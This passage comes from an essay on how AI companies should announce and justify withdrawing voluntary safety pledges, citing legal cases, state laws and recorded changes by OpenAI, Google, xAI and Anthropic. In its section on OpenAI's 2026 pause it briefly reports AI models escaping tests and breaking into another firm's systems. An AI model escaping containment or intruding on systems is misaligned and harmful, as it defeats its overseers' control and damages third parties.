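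To object usefully, people also need to know the company's reasons while it can still change its mind. Suppose a company wants to end outside testing because the testers have found nothing in two years. A tester might reply that the company gave her only three days with each model. If she first hears the reason on the day the testing ends, her reply comes too late to affect the decision. A company should therefore announce a change twice if it can, first as a proposal and then as a decision.

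A company that decides to drop a safety pledge should announce the decision within days, and its sales staff and recruiters should stop quoting the pledge immediately. After the decision, any customer who signs up because of the pledge is paying for something the company knows she won't get. Waltons was in a similar position when it let the Mahers go on building. Before the decision, managers should be able to discuss a bad pledge in private, but if the company thinks a change is likely, it can at least say so to anyone who asks.

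### Pacific Bell's managers

Pacific Bell gave its managers a general warning nearly two years before it announced the end of its promise of job security, and at least five months' notice before the promise ended. According to the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the chief executive wrote to managers in January 1990 that the company might not be able to keep the policy, and that it would tell them immediately if it reached that point. In October 1991 the company announced that the policy would end on April 1, 1992. The same day it published a replacement, which offered severance pay to managers who left and better pensions to those who stayed.

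Sixty former managers sued Pacific Bell. Fifty-two had signed releases giving up their claims, and the federal courts enforced the releases. The other eight argued that the company had promised to keep the policy until its business plan was in serious trouble, which had never happened.

The majority rejected the managers' argument because it thought the condition too vague to determine how long the policy would last. It then applied three tests to how Pacific Bell had ended the policy, and found that the company had kept it for a reasonable time (six years), given more than reasonable notice, and not interfered with vested benefits such as pensions. The managers said that job security was a vested benefit, but the court disagreed. The notice requirement also helped the court explain why the promise hadn't been illusory, since Pacific Bell couldn't drop it at will.

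Chief Justice George, who dissented, thought that no amount of notice could end the policy before its condition was met. Pacific Bell had conceded that it was not claiming to have met the condition, and had told managers in 1986 that the wording was "not intended to be an 'easy out'". George would have let the company offer new recruits different terms and negotiate with existing managers for their consent. His view is closer than the majority's to the ordinary morality of promising.

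The majority also held that the managers had accepted the new terms by continuing to work. Arizona's highest court had rejected that idea a year earlier, in a case where a company changed its rules on layoffs and dismissed the plaintiffs ten days after the change took effect. The Arizona court worried that an employer could otherwise rewrite a promise and fire someone on the same day. It seems right about consent, at least morally, because staying in a job isn't the same as agreeing to new terms.

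An AI company could cite *Asmus* to show that an open-ended pledge doesn't have to last forever, but it would have to meet the same three tests. If it announced a pledge in spring, signed up customers over the summer and ended the pledge in autumn, it would probably fail the first test, however much notice it gave.

### How formal a notice has to be

English judges have been less strict about the form of a notice. Tungsten Electric paid to use Tool Metal's patents. e-lawresources' *Tool Metal Manufacturing v Tungsten* gives the terms as a 10% royalty, plus 30% "compensation" if sales passed 50 kilograms in any month. Tool Metal agreed to waive the compensation during the Second World War. In March 1946, when the companies were already in court, it demanded compensation again in a counterclaim. It later sued for the payments due from January 1947, which came to £84,050 for about the first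 three years.

In *Tool Metal Manufacturing Company Ltd v Tungsten Electric Company Ltd* (1955), Tungsten argued that the counterclaim was not proper notice because Tool Metal had denied in it that there was any arrangement to end, and had given no date for ending one. In the House of Lords, Viscount Simonds answered that Tungsten must have known from the counterclaim that the concession was over. Tungsten then had nine months to put its affairs in order, and nobody disputed that this was enough. "Equity is not held in a strait-jacket," he wrote, though he accepted that fairness might sometimes require a notice with a date.

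A public pledge seems to require explicit notice of withdrawal. Tungsten was a single company with lawyers, and it had received a document demanding money. The people who rely on a safety pledge are scattered, and most will never read a court filing. If an AI company argues in a lawsuit that its pledge was never binding, a hospital in another state can't reasonably be expected to work out that the testing will stop.

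### Gateway Learning and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with a company that changed a public promise without proper notice. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised parents on its website that it would not rent out their personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised to announce any material change on the site or by email, and to let customers opt out (FTC, 2004).

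In April 2003 Gateway began renting parents' details to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and sex. On June 20 it posted a new policy that allowed this. It didn't contact existing customers, and the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) adds that the new text didn't show what had changed. Gateway stopped renting the data on July 1.

The FTC charged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its promise while the promise was still on its website, and again by failing to give the notice it had promised. It also charged that Gateway had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information that parents had provided under the old one. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Gateway settled without admitting a violation and gave up the $4,608 it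 had earned. The settlement barred it from applying any later material change to information it already held unless the customer actively agreed. Gateway's own policy had offered customers only the chance to opt out.

In some AI pledges, the equivalent of information already collected is obvious. If a company withdraws a promise not to train its models on users' conversations, conversations held under the promise should stay out of the training data. An employee who publicly criticised her company while it promised not to punish criticism should stay protected for what she said. Outside testing is harder to divide into old and new, but a hospital that signed a two-year contract because of the testing pledge has good reason to expect tested models for those two years.

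The charge of deception is less useful against a company that withdraws openly. The charge applies when a company's actions differ from what it tells the public, and the company can avoid that either by keeping its promise or by announcing that it has stopped. This gives the company a strong reason to announce its withdrawal but only a weak one to keep the promise. The charge of unfairness goes further because it protects people who acted before the announcement.

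The FTC wouldn't need a formal contract or even precise wording to act. The law firm's 2023 note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, points out that the agency looks at the overall impression a claim makes on a reasonable consumer. The FTC has also acted against companies that falsely said they followed voluntary privacy principles.

In 2026, however, the FTC has focused more on AI models' answers than on whether developers keep their safety pledges. On July 1 it proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what consumers reasonably expect, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the proposal creates no new legal obligations by itself. Inside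 Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains that the agency's earlier work on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do. The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a public case over a dropped safety pledge. Its chairman also helps lead the White House task force that negotiates with the same companies, which may make such a case less likely.

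The reasoning behind the FTC's proposal would still apply to a safety pledge. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC treats AI companies' statements about accuracy, including their marketing, as promises that consumers rely on. If an advertisement can contain a promise of accuracy, a signed commitment to test models is surely a promise too. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the agency may have no viable case under the proposal, because it would ordinarily need a material statement, omission or promise that was likely to mislead. That objection is weaker against a safety pledge, because the companies published the words themselves.

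### What the law requires when a safety framework changes

Three American states have passed nearly identical rules on changes to safety frameworks. California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification "within 30 days". New York's amended RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and Illinois's SB 315, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use almost the same sentence. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of SB 315 also takes effect that month, but its duties on frameworks and audits don't take effect until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

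On the most natural reading, the thirty days begin when the company makes the change, so it could weaken its framework on June 1 and tell the public on July 1. It would have to be careful in between, because the old version might still be on its website and all three laws forbid materially misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. It also couldn't drop a safeguard before amending the framework, since the laws require it to comply with whatever framework it has. But none of the laws requires the company to warn customers or legislators before the change.

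Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog, with a version number and date, explaining how and why the framework changed. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

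| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The new framework and a justification | The public | Within 30 days after a material change |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The new framework and a justification | The public | Within 30 days after a material change |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework duties from January 2028) | The new framework and a justification, plus a yearly outside audit that explains any material departures from the law's requirements | The public, with redactions to the audit | Within 30 days after a material change. The audit report follows within 30 days after the company receives it |
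| EU code of practice (for signatories) | The updated framework with a changelog | The AI Office | Within five business days after the company confirms the update |

The advance requirements in these rules apply to new models, not to weaker promises. Under the EU code, a company must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The American laws require a report on each new model by the day the company deploys it. New York originally also required developers to have safety protocols in place before releasing a model and to send them to the authorities. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text no longer requires developers to publish their safety plans before release. By contrast, California's agreement with OpenAI requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general written notice 21 days before it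 consents to certain changes.

The EU code limits changes by requiring an updated framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art", while the state laws mostly require a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes to satisfy the law, as Anthropic does, could also argue that the thirty-day rule doesn't apply to the voluntary policy. Meeting the legal deadline is therefore a poor test of whether a company gave fair notice of dropping a promise.

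### A checklist for the notice

Someone judging a notice can ask eight questions about it.

1. Does it give a date in advance? The date should be when the old safeguard stops, not when the new document comes into force, if those differ.
2. Will the people affected see it? A company that announced the pledge at the White House shouldn't bury its end in a footnote. Frankfurt Kurnit report that, under the FTC's proposal, a disclosure has to be more prominent the further a practice departs from what users would expect. The same rule suits a withdrawal. A new test threshold may need only a changelog, but the end of a promise to pause needs a headline and an email to customers.
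3. Does it show the old and new text together, with every deletion marked? A summary is useful as well, but the company chooses what goes into it.
4. Does it give the real reasons, with evidence that an outsider could challenge? If cost or competition played a part, the company should say so.
5. Does it say whom the company consulted, what they advised and whether any of them objected? "We spoke to a range of experts" could describe ten people who all said no.
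6. Does it leave alone what people did or earned under the old promise?
7. Does it say what the company will do for people who relied on the pledge, and whom they should contact?
8. Does it say what will replace the pledge, or admit that nothing will?

A company that replaces a safety promise will usually claim that the replacement is better. *The Point of Promises*, by Riedener and Schwind, defines the "point" of a promise as the reason the promisor gave, openly or by implication, for doing the thing for the promisee's sake. In one example, Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that her friend Joel can find her in a crowd. She can generally wear an equally visible yellow coat instead, provided that she tells him in good time. In another, Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week. She can't send him Led Zeppelin records instead, even if they would cheer him up,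 because an evening with a friend and an evening with records are such different goods that she can't simply declare one as good as the other on his behalf.

Like Eve, a company that replaces one competent outside tester with another has arguably kept its promise, though it should still tell people about the change. A company that replaces outside testing with a $10 million grant for safety research is more like Alice. The grant may do a lot of good, and the company should describe it in the notice, but the people who wanted the models tested haven't got what the company promised them.

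### How long the notice should be

The notice period should be long enough for the slowest reasonable person who relied on the pledge to adjust. Some people are reasonably slow because their work requires it, such as hospital staff who have to test new software before using it on patients. The company doesn't have to allow for someone who ignores the announcement for months, or whose reliance it could not have foreseen.

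In an invented example, a company decides at the end of February 2027 to end its promise of outside testing. An engineer, a hospital and a state legislature have relied on that promise. The engineer needs four months to find another job. The hospital needs nine months: two to choose a new supplier, four to test its model and three to move. The legislature held back a bill because the company's lobbyists pointed to the promise. It meets from January to May, it is too late to introduce bills in the 2027 session, and a law passed in the next session would take effect on July 1, 2028. The table shows when each would be ready if the company announced its decision immediately, or if it waited until November.

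| Who relied on the pledge | Ready if notice comes on March 1, 2027 | Ready if notice comes on November 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | July 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| Hospital | December 1, 2027 | August 1, 2028 |
| Legislature | July 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
| Earliest fair end date | July 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 |

A notice period can be long enough for everyone to adjust and still begin too late. If the company announces its decision in March, the legislature needs the longest to adjust, and the notice lasts sixteen months. If it waits until November, the hospital needs the longest, and nine months is enough. Keeping quiet for eight months therefore delays the end of the pledge by only one month, but it lets the company keep signing up customers who believe that the testing will continue.

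A developer would probably object that sixteen months is far too long to wait in AI, where it might release several models in a year. That may be right, but the company's own lobbyists caused the delay by giving legislators a reason not to act. A legislature also needs only one fair opportunity to pass a law. If it meets and decides not to, the company doesn't have to wait for it to change its mind.

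The company can shorten the notice period by helping people adjust. It could pay for the hospital to switch faster, or keep an older, tested model available until the hospital has switched. It could have avoided most of the problem by writing a notice period into the original pledge. If it had promised outside testing "until we give 180 days' public notice", legislators would have known how far they could rely on the promise, and might have passed the bill anyway.

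### When there is no time

Sometimes a company has to stop doing what it promised before it can warn anyone. If it discovers that a testing firm has leaked dangerous information, for example, it should stop sharing models with that firm the same day.

In an emergency, a company can give notice after it acts, but it still has to give notice. It can quickly write a short statement that it has suspended a safeguard, with the reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. New York's law will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that can send such a report to a government can tell the public within three days that it has stopped keeping a promise. The full notice, with marked-up text and evidence, can follow a few weeks later.

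The company should also suspend only what the emergency affects. If one testing firm has a leak, the company can use another. A rival's new model is rarely an emergency in this sense, because companies usually know their rivals are working on one.

A detailed notice that a company is ending a security commitment may help an attacker. SB 53 offers a sensible compromise by letting developers remove details from published documents for reasons such as cybersecurity. They must still describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A company could likewise tell the public which security commitment it is ending, and give the details privately to regulators and to customers who need them.

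### What the company still owes afterwards

Even if it gave ample notice, a company that withdraws without a release still owes an explanation, an apology and, where possible, repair to the people it made the promise to.

The explanation should begin by admitting that there was a promise. If a company writes only about its "evolving approach", its promisees have to work out for themselves that it has stopped doing what it said it would do. The apology may be awkward if the company thinks it made the right decision, but Owens's example of the reallocated drug shows that someone can act rightly and still owe an apology. The company's lawyers may worry that a court will treat an apology as an admission, which is a reason to word it carefully. But a company that never admits it made a promise will find it harder to convince people of its next one.

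What counts as repair depends on how people relied on the promise:

- The company can pay the hospital's costs of moving to another supplier.
- It can let the engineer leave early without losing shares she was about to earn.
- It can tell the legislators plainly that the pledge no longer exists, and stop arguing that voluntary commitments make their bill unnecessary.

Gateway also had to hand over the money it had made by breaking its promise. An AI company could estimate what it earned by launching a model three weeks early without tests, and spend that money on independent testing.

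Most members of the public have no costs to bill the company for, so the best repair for them is usually for the company to do as much of what it promised as it still can. Riedener and Schwind contrast two broken promises. Nathan promises his children not to smoke, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, and he must not smoke again, because the reason for his promise is as good as before. Melody promises her partner to be faithful, then has an affair that ends the relationship. She owes an apology and perhaps some form of reparation, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate, because the reason for her promise has gone.

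A company that releases one model without the outside tests it promised is usually in Nathan's position. It should have outsiders test the next model before release. It should also let them test the model it already released, because people are still using it and the tests might find something the company can fix.

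## How AI companies have changed, kept or dropped their pledges

AI companies rarely report publicly what they did about each of their safety pledges, so outsiders have had to piece together how often the pledges are kept.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept their pledges, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had satisfied them by the end of 2024. They counted only evidence the companies had published. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

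The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this average, which can't be right. With three indicators and 16 companies there were 48 points to win. Only five companies won any, and none won all three, so the total was at most ten points, or 21%. Eight points would give 17%.)

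A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of action, so a company that scored zero may still have done something. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish what they had done. A company that guards its model weights well has some reason not to describe how. Some of the eleven companies mostly don't develop their own models.

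High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

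The 53% figure is closer to the share of promises for which a patient outsider could find evidence than to the share that companies kept. For the rest, a promisee would have to take the company's word. The study also can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. For example, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would probably have advertised anyway.

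### The July 2026 review

Newer scorings measure other things, such as how much companies promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median. A company with a low score could still keep every promise in its framework.

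The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked at whether companies had retreated from their safety commitments. NPR stations covered the review in July 2026, and WBUR reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that the leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to June 3. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

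The review found that four of nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. Only five of the nine had published a framework. The fifth, xAI, had less to weaken, because the review found no procedure in its framework connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

This count is based on the experts' comments, not on a clause-by-clause comparison of old and new texts, and "weakened" covers quite different changes. For example, the reviewers' complaint about OpenAI concerns the clause on rivals that the company published in 2025, while Google's first framework already let it adopt additional protocols instead of pausing. The institute also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it was likely to judge retreats on pausing severely.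 Even so, the finding is better evidence than a list of scandals, because the institute chose the companies before it knew which of them had retreated.

### Eight changes and failures

The table covers companies other than Anthropic. "None known" in the last column means that nobody outside the company appears to have publicly agreed to the change.

| Company and date | Old wording | New wording | Notice | Reason given | Outside agreement |
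|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage rules, January 2024 | Ban on "military and warfare" uses | Ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" | A dated new page that did not point out the deletion | Clearer rules | None known |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, disputed since May 2024 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for alignment, over four years | Text unchanged | None | None for a shortfall. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across the company | None known |
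| Google's AI Principles, February 4, 2025 | "We will not design or deploy" AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | A blog post that day that did not mention the deletion | Global competition, in which democracies should lead | None known |
| xAI's framework, February to August 2025 | A framework before the Paris summit, then a revised one "within three months" of a draft | Text unchanged. The finished framework is dated August 20 | None known | None known | None known |
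| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to April 2025 | Reports on all significant new models | Text unchanged. The report came about three weeks after the model | None known | The first release was experimental | No. Sixty UK lawmakers objected |
| OpenAI's framework, April 15, 2025 | Tracks persuasion, and tests versions fine-tuned for misuse | Handles persuasion elsewhere, and mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights it will release | Same day, with a change log | Persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm | None known |
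| Google's framework, April 17, 2026 | Critical capability levels only | Adds lower levels in some areas | A note added to a post from September 2025 | To spot less extreme risks sooner | None known, though adding a safeguard needs none |
| OpenAI's framework, rewrite announced August 18, 2026 | "Halt further development" at Critical until it specifies safeguards | None yet when announced | Before the new text | To reflect more capable models | None known. OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations |

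In these cases, companies openly amended a pledge, edited it without announcing the change, or left the text unchanged but didn't do what it promised. The difference matters to outsiders mainly because they have to search for each kind in a different way.

### Amendments that companies announce

OpenAI openly amended its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, publishing the new text with a twelve-item change log and an announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), on the same day. In the log, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The new framework counted a harm as severe only if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI said persuasion didn't qualify.

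Critics disagreed about the revision. The headline of Goldman and Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, said that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post, objected that the most extreme persuasive abilities in the first version were beyond anything society could deal with unaided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified". It welcomed the attention to models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use, but doubted that the framework was "much of a commitment". An amendment can improve a policy overall and still drop something that a particular promisee cared about.

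A change log may not show every pledge that a company has weakened or dropped. OpenAI's 2023 framework said that the company would test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning in these tests only as an example of how to test a model whose weights the company will release. The list of changes didn't mention this, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out at the time, so a reader had to compare the two full texts to find it.

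Google disclosed that it had changed its AI Principles, but not what it had removed. It had adopted them in 2018, after thousands of employees signed a letter protesting its work on a Pentagon drone project and asking for a policy that it would never build warfare technology. In February 2025, Google removed the whole list of uses it had ruled out, including weapons. In its post that day, it discussed competition between countries and the new principles, and in a note on the 2018 announcement it said only that there had been updates. Reporters found the deletion by comparing the old and new pages.

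Google could point out that its principles page had warned that the list might evolve. On the middle reading of amendment clauses, that warning would let Google adjust the distinction between a weapon and a navigation system, but not abandon it. The employees also seem to be unusually clear promisees, because they asked for an assurance and many stayed after they got most of it. Someone who signed the letter and still works at Google could release the company from its promise to her, but there is no sign that Google asked anyone to do so.

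### Edits that nobody announces

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on military uses from its usage rules in what was close to a silent edit. The new page had a date and said that the company had rewritten the rules to make them clearer, but it did not mention the ban's removal. The Intercept noticed the deletion two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security uses fitted its mission.

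A company that changes its safety pledges quietly isn't always weakening them. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its safety framework by adding a dated passage to a post from the previous September. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, noted that the new version was the only one of the four to appear without a press release, but judged it an improvement overall.

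An outsider needs a copy of the old page to detect a silent edit. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, and the edit happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new. If the company announced nothing in that period, it probably made the change silently. The archive misses some pages and may save them months apart, so it is safer for anyone who relies on a pledge to save a copy on the day they read it. Copies are also available in AGORA's collection, which includes OpenAI's original 2023 framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version.

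Automated trackers can detect some changes to companies' published policies. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* records when the service last captured Google's page, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. If a company changes even a comma, the hash will almost certainly change too, so a reader can check that a saved text is the one the tracker captured. But a changed hash doesn't show whether the company deleted a promise or corrected a typo. In July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) flagged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that turned out to be a new link in a list of references. In August it reported that OpenAI had replaced several documents featured on its safety page, including the April 2025 framework, with newer ones. Removing a policy from the featured documents doesn't repeal it, though readers may find it harder to find.

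In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California and EU law, and said that its older framework still covered practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). An outsider who follows only the newer framework could therefore miss the end of a voluntary promise.

### Promises that stay on the page

A company can stop doing something it still promises to do, and comparing texts won't reveal this. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to behave as intended. OpenAI said it was dedicating to this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team broke up in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar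 with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for more.

OpenAI appears to have broken its pledge of computing power for superintelligence alignment, though the wording leaves it a defence. The pledge runs for four years, until July 2027, and covers work on the problem by any team. The amount is also fixed at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power has since grown tenfold, the whole pledge would take about 2% of one year's supply, so OpenAI could still keep it fairly easily. The company could settle the dispute by publishing how much computing power it has spent on the problem. Researchers who joined because of the pledge might reply that they needed the computing power in 2024.

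Like the other Seoul signatories, xAI promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. It published a draft that month, which it expected to apply only to future models, and said it would update the policy within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noted that xAI had published no update by the May 10 deadline. The Future of Life Institute dates the framework it reviewed to August 20, so xAI was about six months late if a draft for future models doesn't count. The Seoul text sets no standard of completeness, so one could argue that the draft does count. Either way, xAI missed its own May deadline.

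Other signatories did worse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) gives the same number and calls implementation mixed. Twenty companies had signed by then, so eight had apparently published no policy. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework of their own.

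Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, and published a first, rather thin safety report in mid-April. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a complaint by 60 UK lawmakers that Google had broken its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

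The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments, and the 2023 White House list promises reports on significant public releases, but neither sets a deadline for those reports. Google could therefore argue that a late report still meets its commitments. A reasonable reader would probably expect the report by the time the public can use the model, since the report is supposed to help people decide whether and how to use it. Calling a release "experimental" doesn't make it less public. The lawmakers couldn't have released Google from its promise on behalf of everyone else, but their letter makes it difficult to claim that the audience in Britain had accepted the delay.

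An outsider looking for failures of this kind should list every promise that has a date, a number or a required document, and check each when it falls due. Outsiders depend on auditors, employees and reporters to check promises about what happens inside a company, such as how it divides its computing power or protects its model weights.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's decision to slow its work in August 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a company making a sacrifice that its pledge seemed to require. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused the Astra work that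 didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI says it restarted that run on August 28. On September 1 it rated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

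Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was only partly right in reporting that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. The 2025 framework required extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, which covers the restrictions on Astra. But the two-week pause also applied to other models and followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it seems to have gone beyond what the framework required.

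In another respect, OpenAI may have done too little. Under the framework, it was to halt development of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" to match, yet some Astra training continued throughout August. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical, and that the controls it announced on August 7 were the required specification. A stricter reader would say that the framework's detailed list of security controls covered only the lower, High level, and that a company that can't rule out Critical should act as if the model has reached it. On the published evidence, OpenAI probably fulfilled the purpose of its promise, but it is less clear that it followed the exact wording.

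Outsiders can't calculate what the pause cost OpenAI, but the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that the pause came as investors were complaining about slow growth. Quarterly revenue had risen to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu also quoted sceptics who asked how outsiders could tell whether a company had paused for safety or because a training run was going badly.

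OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as keeping an earlier promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. He may be sincere, but OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm, so it had plenty of other reasons to pause and check its security. The pause shows that OpenAI could tolerate the consequences of slowing down, but it is weaker evidence that it did so because of the promise. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, which also paused some training that summer, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

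OpenAI may have stopped again soon afterwards. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report in The Verge, says OpenAI halted training on its top models from September 20 after another escape. If so, the company was willing to slow down more than once, though again after an incident.

### How far the famous cases mislead

Most of the changes in the table are listed because somebody complained. Reporters have little reason to write that a company published a report on time, so news coverage exaggerates how often companies break promises. Suppose companies made 200 promises, kept 190 and dropped ten, and reporters covered eight of the dropped promises and two of the kept ones. Eight of the ten stories would be about broken promises, although companies had broken only one promise in twenty.

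A neglected security promise can also go unreported because nobody outside the company can see the neglect. The Superalignment dispute came to light because prominent researchers resigned and people talked to a reporter. A similar dispute at a company with more contented or more frightened staff might never become public.

Counts that include every company avoid some of this bias. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had apparently published no framework ten months after the deadline, and four of the five companies with frameworks in the July 2026 review had weakened a pledge to pause. These figures support the worry that companies often miss even simple deadlines and tend to loosen promises to pause as their models get closer to triggering a pause. They don't show that companies drop most of their promises. Some revisions added safeguards, and OpenAI did slow down.

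The table also gives some support to the idea that companies change their pledges without asking anyone to release them. It could be missing changes that were agreed privately, but a company that had obtained a release would have good reason to publicise it. Companies usually gave notice on the day of the change, if they gave any. The exception is the planned rewrite of OpenAI's framework, which the company announced before publishing a new text.

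The six companies in the White House Accord each have three tasks due by December 31, 2026. Listing those eighteen promises now will allow another fair count, in January 2027, of how many the companies have kept.

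## Applying the steps to Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause has caused more argument than most changes to AI companies' pledges. It is a good case for the six questions because Anthropic keeps its old policies online and people who helped write, defend or attack them have argued about them in public.

### Nine versions of one policy

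In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called "a public commitment to a concrete framework". The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. For example, a model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse belonged at ASL-3 and needed stronger protection against theft and abuse. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme meant "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the required safety procedures. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

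Anthropic also told readers that it would update the policy to define the higher levels and make "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures".

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Makes the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Keeps the commitment, but allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three and makes the required safeguards less specific |
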